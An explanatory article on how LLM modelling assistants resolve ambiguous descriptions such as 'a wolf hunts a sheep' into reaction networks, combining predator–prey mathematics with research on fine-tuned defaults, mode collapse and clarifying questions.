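# How AI modelling assistants interpret ambiguous descriptions: learned defaults and user preferences

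## What must be decided when a description is turned into a formal model?

People now type sentences like "A wolf hunts a sheep" into AI modelling assistants. These programs use language models to turn a description of a system in ordinary language into a formal model, which is a precise statement, in reactions, equations, constraints or code, that a computer can run or solve. The wolf sentence is compatible with more than one model. A simulation has to update the counts of wolves and sheep at every hunt. The sheep count presumably drops by one, though some hunts fail. The wolf count may stay the same, or it may rise because a fed wolf breeds. The sentence also does not specify how often hunts happen, or whether twice as many sheep means twice as many kills. Each way of filling these gaps is a reading, that is, a formal model (or part of one) compatible with the description. A person or a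 program has to choose a reading before the computer can run anything.

### From reactions to equations

A common formalism for such systems is the reaction network, which lists the interactions that can occur, what each one uses up and produces, and how fast it happens. The name comes from chemistry, but the entities, or "species", need not be molecules. In *Computable sufficient conditions for comparing stochastic reaction networks* (2026), a species can be any homogeneous group of entities that meet members of other groups and turn into something else, so susceptible people, infected people, wolves and sheep can all be species.

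Infection makes a good first example:

S + I → 2I

The reactants are on the left and the products are on the right. Each time the reaction fires, it removes one susceptible person (S) and one infected person (I) and adds two infected people, so S falls by one and I rises by one. The original infected person stays infected but must still appear on the left, because without that I the reaction would describe people falling ill without contact with anyone infected.

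The speed depends on a rate constant, here α, and on a rule for combining it with the populations. The usual rule, mass action, multiplies the constant by the reactant populations to give α·S·I, because S·I is the number of possible pairs of susceptible and infected people. SciML's *Library of Basic Chemical Reaction Network Models*, part of the documentation for an open-source simulation package, starts with 99 susceptible people, one infected person and α = 0.001, so the initial rate is 0.099 infections per unit of time. Once the population has split 50–50, there are 2,500 possible pairs and the rate is 2.5.

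To get differential equations from the list, take each species in turn, multiply its net change in each reaction by that reaction's rate, and add up the results:

dS/dt = −α·S·I

dI/dt = +α·S·I

Here dS/dt is the rate at which S changes. A second reaction for recovery, I → R with constant β, subtracts β·I from the second line and adds a third line, dR/dt = β·I. Together, these equations form the SIR model, a simple textbook model of an epidemic.

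This step is mechanical, and software does it reliably, but some choices remain, such as which rate law to use. Mass action is one option. Another is the Michaelis–Menten law, which sets the rate at v·X/(X + K). This rate climbs towards a ceiling v as X grows and reaches half of it at X = K. *Layered mixed matrices and reaction networks* (2026) matches these two laws with the first two "Holling types", ecologists' standard curves for how much a predator eats as prey becomes more plentiful. The second type suits a predator whose intake is limited, such as a wolf that can eat only so many sheep a week.

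The modeller must also choose how to run the list of reactions. Kreikemeyer, Jankowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using (Not so) Large Language Models for Generating Simulation Models* that the same reactions can be treated as differential equations or as a series of random individual events. With SciML's numbers, which include β = 0.01, the equations always produce an epidemic. In the random version, the single infected person recovers before infecting anyone about 9% of the time (0.01 out of 0.109), so no epidemic starts.

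If W and S now stand for wolves and sheep, predation can be written as W + S → W, where the sheep dies and nothing else changes, or as W + S → 2W, where the kill also yields a new wolf. Both are defensible. SciML's *The Reaction DSL*, a guide to the same package's notation, gives a reaction of the first form as an ordinary example, while *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) uses the second form to write the classic Lotka–Volterra predator–prey model.

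The missing rate is easier to handle than the missing product. An assistant can write the rate as a named placeholder, k0, and leave the number for later. An ordinary reaction list doesn't allow a similar placeholder on the right-hand side of the arrow, where even a blank means something definite, that both animals disappear.

### Ambiguity, underspecification and vagueness

In everyday speech, all of these gaps count as ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) notes this loose usage but reserves the term for expressions with more than one meaning. A scientist who tried the assistant built by Kreikemeyer and colleagues gave an example of this stricter kind, in which a protein C attaches to a receptor R, but "only if it is bound to ligand L". If "it" refers to the protein, C and L join first and the pair then attaches to R (CL + R → CLR). If "it" refers to the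 receptor, L is already bound to R when C arrives (C + LR → CLR). The two reaction networks therefore have different intermediate species, CL and LR.

A description is underspecified when it leaves out information that the formal model needs. "B decays" has one clear meaning but doesn't give the rate. The encyclopedia's example is "aunt", which has one meaning even though it doesn't specify whether she is a mother's or a father's sister. Modellers often leave out such details. Of the 370 sentence templates that Kreikemeyer and colleagues used to generate practice descriptions, 166 gave no rate.

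A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary, like "scarce" in "wolves starve when sheep are scarce". Ten sheep in a large territory are scarce and ten thousand are not, but no particular number marks the start of scarcity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a vague word as one with an open threshold, so "tall" means taller than t, where t has no fixed value. The modeller has to set t or replace the threshold with a smooth curve.

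It can also be unclear which quantity a vague word refers to. Kreikemeyer and colleagues would like future assistants to handle requests such as "make the infection more lethal". Suppose infected people die with rate constant μ and recover with rate constant β. The share who die is μ/(μ + β), so a modeller can satisfy the request by increasing μ or by lowering β. But the average time a person stays infected is 1/(μ + β), so increasing μ shortens that time and slows the spread, while lowering β lengthens it and speeds up the spread.

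The borders between these categories are disputed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity in which the meanings lie close together, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats vagueness and ambiguity as separate. By the Stanford Encyclopedia's stricter standard, the wolf sentence is mainly underspecified, because "hunt" has no ordinary second sense in which the hunter multiplies. But people who learned ecology through the Lotka–Volterra reactions may well use "hunts" as shorthand for the whole conversion of sheep into wolf. The word would then be fully ambiguous, with one sense for them and another for everyone else.

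### Two formal definitions

Two papers from late 2026 put the problem in terms that a program can test. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, whose experiments concern when a model should ask and when it should assume, call a query q ambiguous when

|A(q)| > 1

A(q) is the set of valid solutions consistent with q, and |A(q)| is the number of solutions in it. Their example is a query about employees' "seniority", which could mean age, rank or joining date, each with its own answer. They add a set of preferences P = {p₁, …, pₙ}, one for each open decision, so that q combined with P has exactly one solution, the solution a that a particular user wants. They don't treat omissions as a separate category, so underspecified queries also count as ambiguous.

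Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, a study of whether assistants fill such gaps silently, work on optimisation problems from business: routes, schedules, production plans. They call a problem statement formulation-incomplete when

|{φ(Pₜ, c) : c ∈ B(Pₜ)}| > 1

P has a different meaning here. Pₜ is the problem statement at turn t of a conversation, which is the user's original brief plus the questions and answers so far. B(Pₜ) is the set of plausible ways to complete it, and c is one of them. The function φ returns the structure (objective, constraints and decision variables) of the formulation that results from c. The braces denote the set of distinct structures. If that set has exactly one member, the statement is formulation-complete.

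A courier problem that doesn't say whether the driver must return to the starting point is ambiguous, because a closed tour and an open one have different constraints. Other descriptions only appear to have a gap. Ge and colleagues point out that "15,000 available production hours" already implies an upper limit on capacity. But a demand of 1,000 units leaves open whether the firm must meet it exactly or may deliver part of it late.

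The wolf sentence fails both tests. A(q) contains at least W + S → W and W + S → 2W. The second definition comes from optimisation, but it also applies here if φ returns the reactants, the products and the form of the rate law. "The wolf merely eats" and "each kill yields a new wolf" are then plausible completions with different structures.

The definitions give different results once the user adds detail. Suppose the description becomes "each hunt removes one sheep, leaves the number of wolves unchanged, and follows mass action". Only the rate constant is missing. Under the first definition, the query is still ambiguous if a valid solution must contain a number, because A(q) then has infinitely many members. Under the second, the description is complete, because constants of 0.01 and 0.02 give the same structure. The second definition is usually more useful to someone building a model, since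 a number is easy to change later. However, models with the same structure can behave differently. For example, the value of a constant can determine whether a disease causes an epidemic.

Both definitions depend on an adjective, "valid" or "plausible", to exclude completions that are logically possible but that nobody would want an assistant to ask about, such as one in which the sheep kills the wolf. Neither definition specifies who judges plausibility. An ecologist who has only ever used the Lotka–Volterra reactions may see only one plausible completion of the wolf sentence and therefore consider the sentence complete. The definitions are exact about what follows once the set of candidates is given, but drawing up that set is the hard part.

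### How a language model arrives at one reading

Researchers were generating models from text before language models existed. Su and Kachitvichyanukul described a natural-language aid for formulating simulation models in 1989, and Cyre, Armstrong and Honcharik took up the same task in *Generating Simulation Models from Natural Language Specifications* (1995). Some even older programs dealt openly with gaps in a description. STUDENT, the algebra program Bobrow presented in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (1964), told its user about any assumption it made. In *Computer verification of the completeness of a simulation problem description* (1971), Hemphill wrote rules that checked a queuing problem for missing information and asked the user questions.

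A language model does not come with a separate checking step of that kind. It splits the input text, the prompt, into short pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program selects one, appends it and repeats the process until the output is finished. A setting called temperature, t, controls the selection. The network gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the probability of that token is

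exp(zᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/t)

where the sum runs over all candidates. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top candidate, and a high one spreads it out.

Suppose an assistant has written "Wolf + Sheep ->" and, at temperature t = 1, continues with one wolf with probability 0.8 and two wolves with probability 0.2 (invented figures). The split is roughly 94 to 6 at t = 0.5 and 67 to 33 at t = 2. As t approaches zero, the assistant writes one wolf every time. This consistency comes from the temperature setting and is not evidence that the description had only one reading. The assistant chooses between two ecological models at an ordinary step of text generation, and nothing in the finished line shows that it made a choice. Assistants that write out their reasoning first may mention both options, but they generate that reasoning by the same procedure.

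Developers can shift these probabilities by adding few-shot examples to the prompt. These are worked pairs of description and formal model, which the language model tends to imitate. Developers can also fine-tune the language model, which changes its weights by training it further on examples of one task. Kreikemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 800 pairs of descriptions and reaction networks. They used a method called LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices A and B, so that the new weights are W + AB. The correction had about 21 million trainable numbers, compared with 7.3 billion in the model. With 30 examples in the prompt, Mistral reproduced the intended network for 43.9% of test descriptions; after fine-tuning, it did so for 84.5%. The intended network is the one from which the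 researchers' generator had produced the description, so the score measures agreement with their conventions as well as skill at translation.

They also tried constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the grammar of the modelling language. This guarantees a well-formed model, but it doesn't help choose between the two reactions for the wolves, because both are well formed.

Finally, the system prompt is a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. Their system prompt assigned the model the role of a translator and included the sentence "Do not provide any explanation", which they added because the model kept producing elaborate commentary on its output. This is sensible when a program has to pass clean code to a simulator, but it also prevents the model from telling the user that it assumed the wolves do not multiply.

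## What can "a predator hunts prey" mean, and how much does the choice matter?

Changing the hunting reaction while keeping the rest of the model fixed shows how much the choice of reaction matters. In the example below, sheep breed (S → 2S) with rate constant a = 1, and wolves die (W → nothing) with rate constant c = 0.5. Hunts follow mass action with constant b = 0.1, so 0.1·S·W hunts happen per unit of time. Every run starts with 10 sheep and 10 wolves. The constants are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe any real herd.

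| What a hunt does | Hunting reaction | Sheep, dS/dt | Wolves, dW/dt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kills the sheep | S + W → W | S − 0.1SW | −0.5W |
| Kills the sheep and adds a wolf | S + W → 2W | S − 0.1SW | 0.1SW − 0.5W |
| Kills the sheep and adds a wolf one time in ten | S + W → 2W (10%), S + W → W (90%) | S − 0.1SW | 0.01SW − 0.5W |
| Adds a wolf, and the sheep survives | S + W → 2W + S | S | 0.1SW − 0.5W |

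### Four outcomes from one sentence

If a hunt only kills the sheep, the number of sheep has no effect on the wolves. Their equation gives W = 10e^(−0.5t), so by t = 10 there are about 0.07 wolves. This is the exponential decay that *Stochastic spatial Lotka-Volterra predator-prey models* (2024) gives for predators living without any prey, although these wolves are surrounded by food. Each sheep's net growth rate is 1 − 0.1W, which starts at zero and climbs towards 1 as the wolves disappear. Adding that rate up over time gives

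S = 10·exp(t − 2(1 − e^(−0.5t)))

or about 30,200 sheep at t = 10. Without wolves there would have been about 220,000. The 0.07 is an average, of course. If the same reactions run as random events, each wolf has a 0.7% chance of living to t = 10, and the whole pack is dead by then in about 93% of runs.

The rule S + W → 2W gives the Lotka–Volterra model. The sheep population is steady when 1 − 0.1W = 0, at 10 wolves, and the wolf population is steady when 0.1S − 0.5 = 0, at 5 sheep. Near this balance point, let S = 5 + x and W = 10 + y, with x and y small enough to neglect their product. This leaves dx/dt = −0.5y and dy/dt = x, which combine to give d²x/dt² = −0.5x. This is the equation for small swings of a pendulum, here with a period of 2π/√0.5, or about 8.9.

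The run starts with twice the balance number of sheep, so its swings are not small. The quantity 0.1S − 0.5 ln S + 0.1W − ln W stays constant throughout a run, which keeps the sheep between 2 and 10 and the wolves between 5.4 and 16.6. A full cycle takes about 9.2 units of time, and the cycles repeat indefinitely at the same size.

If only a fraction e of kills yields a new wolf, the sheep equation does not change, so the balance point still has 10 wolves. Each wolf now produces e·b·S offspring per unit of time, which matches the death rate c when S = c/(eb). For e = 0.1, that is 50 sheep. The period of small swings is still 8.9 because e cancels out. But the starting number of 10 sheep is now only a fifth of the balance number, so the swings are much wider. Sheep range from 10 to 143 and wolves from 3.5 to 22, and each cycle takes about 9.8 units of time.

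If the sheep survives the hunt, nothing limits either population. Sheep grow as 10e^t, and the wolves follow

W = 10·exp(e^t − 1 − 0.5t)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, not the fraction above. At t = 3 there are about 200 sheep and 430 million wolves. A modeller would notice this mistake at once, but the first three readings all produce curves that somebody could take for a result.

### What Lotka and Volterra assumed

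The textbook reaction S + W → 2W is less general than the model Lotka and Volterra published. Lotka (1920), in *Analytical Note on Certain Rhythmic Relations in Organic Systems*, considered a plant and a herbivore feeding on it. He measured both by mass and used separate coefficients for the plant matter destroyed and the animal matter formed. He noted that the two coefficients would be equal if feeding involved no waste and the animal ate nothing else; in general they differ. He had expected any oscillations to die out and was surprised that those in the model did not.

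Volterra arrived at the same equations independently. He announced his results in *Fluctuations in the Abundance of a Species considered Mathematically* (1926) and gave a longer account in English in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species* (1928). He described roughly in words how the phenomenon proceeds and then set out to "translate these words into mathematical language", the job people now give modelling assistants. He too kept the prey's loss per encounter separate from the predator's gain.

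Both men left the conversion rate open, so one new wolf per sheep is a special case. The natural upper limit can be higher. If a sheep weighed 60 kg and a wolf 40 kg, conversion without waste would give one and a half wolves per sheep.

### Functional response, numerical response and conversion efficiency

The hunting reaction combines two things that ecologists name separately. One is the functional response, which is the number of prey that one predator eats per unit of time, as a function of prey density. Krebs (2022), in *Some historical thoughts on the functional responses of predators to prey density*, traces the term to a 1949 paper by Maurice Solomon. In the first three readings the functional response is 0.1S, so at the start each wolf kills one sheep per unit of time.

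The numerical response is the change in predator numbers as prey become more or less plentiful. Sharov (1996), in the lecture notes *Functional and Numerical Response*, calls the term confusing because predators can become more numerous in a place either by breeding or by moving in. Berardo, Geritz and colleagues (2020), in *Interactions between different predator–prey states*, count only births and deaths.

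Conversion efficiency links the two responses. Berardo and colleagues write the general form that covers most published predator–prey models as

dX/dt = g(X)·X − f(X)·Y

dY/dt = γ·f(X)·Y − δ·Y

where X is prey, Y is predators, g is the prey's own growth rate, f is the functional response, δ is the predators' death rate and γ is the conversion factor from prey eaten to predators born. The first three readings differ only in γ, which is 0, 1 and 0.1. Sharov's own example of conversion is one new predator for every ten prey eaten, the same as e = 0.1. The reading in which the sheep survives doesn't fit on this scale, since it has births but no kills.

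In these terms, "a wolf hunts a sheep" is a statement about the functional response. It gives no information about γ.

A constant γ is an assumption. *Consequences of variation in foraging success among predators on numerical response* describes it as one of the most common ways to relate births to feeding. The assumption fails when breeding takes time away from hunting. *Opportunistic random searcher versus intentional search image user* treats this case and gives the example of the male emperor penguin, which does not hunt during the hatching season. The assumption also fails in a model by Berardo and colleagues in which starving predators hunt to survive and only well-fed ones breed. When prey is scarce in that model, more predators are starving, so there are fewer offspring per kill. An ecologist could therefore easily add to the four readings.

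### When each reading is right

S + W → W looks like the worst of the three plausible readings in the example, in large part because the model includes a reaction for wolf deaths but none for births. Over a short period, births and deaths may both be too slow to matter. Berardo and colleagues derive functional responses on this basis, treating hunting as fast and holding the total numbers of predators and prey constant while it happens. A modeller interested in a single month of hunting could leave out wolf deaths as well as births. The pack then stays at 10, and so does the flock, since 1 − 0.1·10 = 0. The flock would grow at 10% per unit of time with nine wolves and shrink at the same rate with eleven.

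In a second case, the wolves have other food. Krebs reports that at Kluane, in the Yukon, most predators focus on snowshoe hares, yet virtually all survive by eating many prey species. If deer keep the wolves alive, the number of wolves may hardly depend on sheep, so a hunt in the model should only remove a sheep.

Other models include births, but in a separate reaction from the hunt. *The effects of stochastic population dynamics on food web structure* (2008) divides each species into hungry and sated individuals. Applied to wolves, a hungry wolf that eats becomes sated, so the hunt alone never changes the number of wolves. In a later reaction, the sated wolf produces a hungry one and becomes hungry again. *Data-driven model reduction of agent-based systems using the Koopman generator* (2020) gives its rules in ordinary language and makes a similar separation. A predator kills a victim within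 its range of vision and can then reproduce with a certain probability.

*Beyond Diagonal Noise* (Yu and Wang, 2026) shows how closely the two ways of writing the model can agree. One version treats the kill and the birth as a single event, and the other has separate reactions for the death of the prey and the birth of the predator. In the notation used here, the separate reactions are S + W → W and S + W → 2W + S. With only the first, the wolves starved, and with only the second, they grew to 430 million. Together, with equal rate constants, the two reactions give exactly the Lotka–Volterra equations.

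Anyone translating a description sentence by sentence can therefore count births twice without noticing, because nothing in the output looks wrong. This happens if an assistant turns "A wolf hunts a sheep" into S + W → 2W and "Fed wolves have pups" into S + W → 2W + S. With both constants at 0.1, the double counting lowers the balance point from 5 sheep to 2.5.

Using S + W → 2W alone is mainly a matter of convenience. It merges a meal and a later birth into one step, which is reasonable if the delay between them is short compared with the cycle. The version with a fraction e is more realistic when a predator needs many meals per offspring, and published models use it. *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity* (McKane and Newman, 2005) includes both hunting reactions, with constants of 0.5 for a kill that adds a predator and 0.1 for one that doesn't,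 so five kills in six produce a new predator.

Even S + W → 2W + S would be a reasonable model if W stood for mosquitoes, which feed on a sheep and breed without killing it. The example makes the same assumption about the sheep's own food, because S → 2S lets them multiply without ever running out of grass. Lotka justified this step for his plants by assuming a source of nourishment so large that it stays effectively constant.

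### When the ambiguity matters

The formal definitions given earlier ignore what the modeller plans to do with the model. A more useful test is to answer the modeller's question under each plausible reading and check whether the answers differ by more than the modeller cares about.

Volterra's original problem is a good test case. The zoologist Umberto D'Ancona had found that the most voracious fish made up a larger share of the catch at Trieste, Venice and Fiume during the First World War, when fishing in the upper Adriatic largely stopped. Volterra proved that each species' average population over a cycle equals its equilibrium value. He then showed that, within limits, removing both species in proportion to their numbers raises the prey's average and lowers the predator's. A halt in fishing should therefore favour the predators.

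Suppose farmers cull both sheep and wolves at a rate of 0.1. Sheep growth falls to a = 0.9 and wolf deaths rise to c = 0.6. Under S + W → 2W, the averages go from 5 sheep and 10 wolves to 6 and 9. With e = 0.1, they go from 50 and 10 to 60 and 9. Sheep rise by 20% and wolves fall by 10% in both cases, so a modeller who wants to know the effect of a cull doesn't need to settle the value of e. But under S + W → W, with no other source of wolves, the cull leaves about 15,400 sheep at t = 10 instead of 30,200. Because the cull now reduces sheep numbers, a modeller needs to choose between this reading and the other two before using the model.

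Other questions divide the readings differently. The average size of the flock is either 5 or 50, depending on e. At t = 0.1, the three readings in which the sheep dies all give between 9.97 and 10.03 sheep, so the treatment of wolf births barely matters.

The separate and combined versions of birth have identical average equations, but Yu and Wang found that their random fluctuations differ. When one event removes a sheep and adds a wolf, random variation pushes the two populations in opposite directions at the same moment. At the Lotka–Volterra balance point, their formula gives a correlation of −0.5 between these random pushes, compared with zero for separate reactions. This makes no difference to a modeller who solves the differential equations, but it could matter to one estimating the risk of extinction.

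The result of the test can also change as the model grows. Suppose the description later adds that the pasture supports at most 40 sheep, so sheep growth slows to S·(1 − S/40). Under S + W → 2W, the wolves need 5 sheep to sustain themselves, so they survive. The equations now settle to steady numbers instead of cycling, although McKane and Newman found that random births and deaths in a finite population keep large cycles going even with such a limit. With e = 0.1, the wolves need 50 sheep, which is more than the pasture can support, so they die out. A modeller who rightly ignored e when asking about the cull would now need to find its value.

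## Where does an assistant's default reading come from?

When neither the description nor the conversation settles a choice, an assistant uses its learned default, the reading that its training made most likely. Outsiders can rarely trace these defaults to their source, because most developers keep their training data secret. The Mistral model that Kreikemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned at the University of Rostock is easier to study, because a program generated all 800 fine-tuning examples and the researchers explain how that program works.

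### The rule behind one default

An assistant has to get from a description to a reaction network. The Rostock program works in the opposite direction, building a network first and then finding words for it:

1. It picks one of three domains at random: systems biology, ecology or epidemiology.
2. It sets the number of reaction classes, from two to four, and draws three to five names from the domain's list. The ecology list has 15 animals.
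3. It builds the reactions. Each class has a rule for their form. Mating, for example, takes a male and a female and returns both parents and a pup.
4. It picks a sentence template that matches the class and fills in the names. ChatGPT wrote an initial list of templates, which the researchers filtered and extended by hand to 370.
5. It strings the sentences together, adding a word like "Additionally" about half the time.

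Ecology has five classes: mating, predation, and three that all the domains share (birth, death and a catch-all). One of the predation examples pairs the sentence "Additionally, Fox feed on Rat" with this network:

Rat + Fox -> Fox @ k0

The rat disappears, the number of foxes stays the same, and k0 stands for the missing rate. For wolves and sheep, the equivalent reaction is S + W → W.

The rule makes sense inside the program because new foxes come from the mating and birth classes, and a predation reaction that also added a fox could count births twice. The rule causes trouble when a user means hunting to include breeding, as one scientist did in the Rostock group's user study.

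### What the accuracy scores measure

The same program wrote another 200 pairs for testing. The researchers used different sentence templates for the two sets so that a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences, but they kept the same rules for the reactions. An answer counted as correct if it contained every reaction in the program's network, with the same reactants, products and rate.

| Model | Preparation | Best accuracy |
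| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 30 examples in the prompt | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 examples in the prompt | 75.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuned on 800 pairs | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30 examples in the prompt | 99% |

Newer models have long since replaced these 2024 ones, so we can't infer much from the figures about how well current assistants translate. They do show how much accuracy depends on seeing the program's conventions. With only five examples in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 95% in ecology and epidemiology but 68% in systems biology. The researchers think this is probably because only one of the five examples came from systems biology. GPT-4o's training presumably included plenty of biochemistry, but not this program's notation for it.

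The test does not measure whether an answer matches what an expert would mean. Suppose an assistant translates everything else perfectly but uses S + W → 2W for predation, as in the Lotka–Volterra model, the best-known model in ecology. One mismatched reaction means the whole answer counts as wrong. If the program draws the five ecological classes with equal chances, predation appears in 48% of ecology descriptions when a class can repeat and in 60% when it can't. Ecology makes up about a third of the data, so this assistant would fail on 16–20% of all descriptions and score 80–84%, no better than the fine-tuned Mistral.

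### How a split in the data becomes a single reading

Fine-tuning makes the recorded answers more probable. Suppose the training data contain many sentences about hunting, a share p of them paired with S + W → W and the rest with S + W → 2W. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the first reaction. Training tries to minimise the average loss

L = −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so the loss is smallest when q = p. A 60/40 split in the data therefore pulls the model's predictions towards 60/40. If every predation example in the Rostock data has the same form as the one about the fox, p is 1 and training pulls the model towards certainty.

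Real training only approaches this minimum. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how close it gets by calculating the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. This probability is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for a 60/40 split and 1 for a model that always gives the same answer. They proved that the model's probability differs from the data's by at most the square root of the excess loss, which is the model's average loss minus the lowest possible average loss.

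They also fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the respondents. With enough survey data, all four came close to the respondents' rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human programmers and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

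If 60% of the training data interprets an ambiguous description one way and 40% another, a well-trained assistant can learn roughly those probabilities. But if it always picks the most likely output, it will use the first reading every time. If users are divided in the same way as the data, 40% of them will get a model they didn't mean.

An assistant that sampled its reading at random would choose the first one 60% of the time, regardless of who was asking. It would be wrong in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of cases, compared with 40% if it always chose the majority reading. The majority reading is therefore the best choice if the assistant has to guess, but it then misreads the same people every time, and its error rate depends on the users rather than the training data. In a department where nine out of ten ecologists mean S + W → 2W, an assistant that defaults to the other reading is wrong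 90% of the time.

Many assistants keep giving the same answer even when the temperature setting allows variety. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. At temperature 1, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70/30.

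They linked the problem to instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Averaged over five such tasks, the share of probability in the wrong place was 0.20 for the raw version of Mistral 7B and 0.45 for the instruction-tuned version, which the Rostock group started from. This is compatible with the survey results, because instruction data probably contain one recorded answer for most requests, which gives the model little variety to learn.

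Real gaps in descriptions can have the same effect as the artificial task of choosing between A and B. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three coding models simple Python tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory instructions, and ran each task ten times. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. One task, which was already unclear in the original benchmark, asked for the maximum value in a list of integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number, whereas the benchmark's tests required the largest integer.

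On the remaining tasks, the readings varied from run to run. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also observed this in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. In their example, which used the phrase "filtered by" a threshold, some programs kept the items above the threshold and others kept the items below. A user who runs the assistant only once can't tell whether its reading is a consistent default or the result of chance.

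### What general assistants learn from texts and raters

A general-purpose assistant has no predation rule like the Rostock program's. Its first defaults come from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Textbooks usually present predation through the Lotka–Volterra model, so such an assistant may well lean towards S + W → 2W, the opposite of the Rostock default, though this is a guess based on indirect evidence.

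Tewari, Dahl and colleagues, in *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, asked GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to reconstruct published networks from lists of genes. The models recovered 64–91% of the reactions in the core metabolism of *E. coli*, but only 24–65% of those in three signalling networks within cells. The researchers suggest that the models may have done better on *E. coli* because more has been written about it. However, they tested which reactions a model could recall, not how it chooses between two readings of a sentence.

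Later training can also create a default. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes an open model that often wrote about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno traced this to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. The case resembles the Rostock one, except that the default did not come from a written rule.

Developers then usually train the model on people's preferences between answers. A standard form of this training ideally multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in their reward scores and β controls how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. If the odds start at 60/40 and raters slightly favour the more common reading, the split becomes 80/20 when d equals β and 92/8 when d is twice β.

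Raters do seem to be biased toward answers to which a raw model already assigns a higher probability. Skobelev and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators tended to prefer such answers even when the alternatives were equally correct. Researchers disagree about which stage of training narrows the output most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work that attributes the narrowing to preference training and not to the fine-tuning before it, while Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison in which the stage that narrowed output most varied by model family.

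Preference training may also discourage assistants from asking users which reading they mean. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this happens because raters usually see a conversation and rank only the possible next replies. A clarifying question then looks incomplete next to a full answer, even if the answer assumes what the user meant.

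Suppose ten raters read the wolf sentence, and six of them have S + W → W in mind. They compare two replies, one that gives this reaction and one that asks whether the kill leads to new wolves. The direct answer wins the vote because it gives six raters exactly what they wanted. Zhang and colleagues instead let each rater answer the question and see the resulting reply before judging. The question can then satisfy all ten raters, compared with six for the direct answer. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

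They tested this on short factual questions, with language models playing the users. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system gives each user the expected answer without adding wrong ones. Three small models trained to ask questions scored 33 to 37 when the training labels accounted for the next exchange, compared with 28 to 31 when the labels came from an ordinary single-reply scorer. These systems always asked, so the comparison shows that single-reply scoring is poor at recognising useful questions, but it doesn't prove that such scoring is why commercial assistants answer straight away. Two years later, *Let Me Clarify* (2026) still called clarifying behaviour scarce in practice.

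The Rostock assistant was not designed to ask questions either. Its system prompt allowed only the formal output, and every answer in the 800 training pairs was a reaction network. Where the researchers used constrained decoding, it would also have blocked any question. As a result, the assistant chooses a reading without telling or asking the user, though these constraints do not determine which reading it chooses.

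### Different models, different defaults

If defaults come from training, they should change when the training does. Yang, Shi and colleagues (*What Prompts Don't Say*, 2025) tested this with 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They left some requirements out of each prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, it did at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather.

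They then compared successive versions of the same models. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. For example, output from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to be easy to skim than output from the May version.

Newer models show similar shifts. Amplifying, a company that sells such measurements, looked at which software tools Claude models choose when the user doesn't name any. According to *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Claude Fable wrote custom code instead of using an existing tool in 21.4% of its choices, up from 11% two model generations earlier. Claude Opus 4.8, a sibling model, did so in 20.5% of cases on the same prompts, and the company attributes the rise to the generation rather than to Fable alone. A modelling assistant's reading of "hunts" could change in the same way after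 an update, and a modeller who reused an old description would then get a different ecosystem.

### Why assistants need defaults

No assistant could formalise a description without defaults. The wolf sentence leaves at least four choices open, including whether the sheep dies and whether hunting stops in winter. At that rate, an assistant without defaults would have to ask 40 questions about a ten-sentence description. The user's answers would also be in ordinary language, so they would leave new gaps to ask about. Zhang and colleagues point out that ambiguity lets people speak concisely by leaving out whatever the context makes clear.

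Many defaults are also what users want. Yang, Shi and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers had already published, and models met 65.2% of these even when the prompt left them out. Models were less reliable when a prompt listed many requirements. GPT-4o and a weaker model, Llama 3.3, met an average of 98.7% of requirements when each was given alone, but with 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 79.7%. When the researchers used a search program to choose which requirements to leave out of Llama's prompts, accuracy rose by 3.8% and the prompts became more than 40% shorter. Newer models probably follow long instructions better, so the drop may be smaller now.

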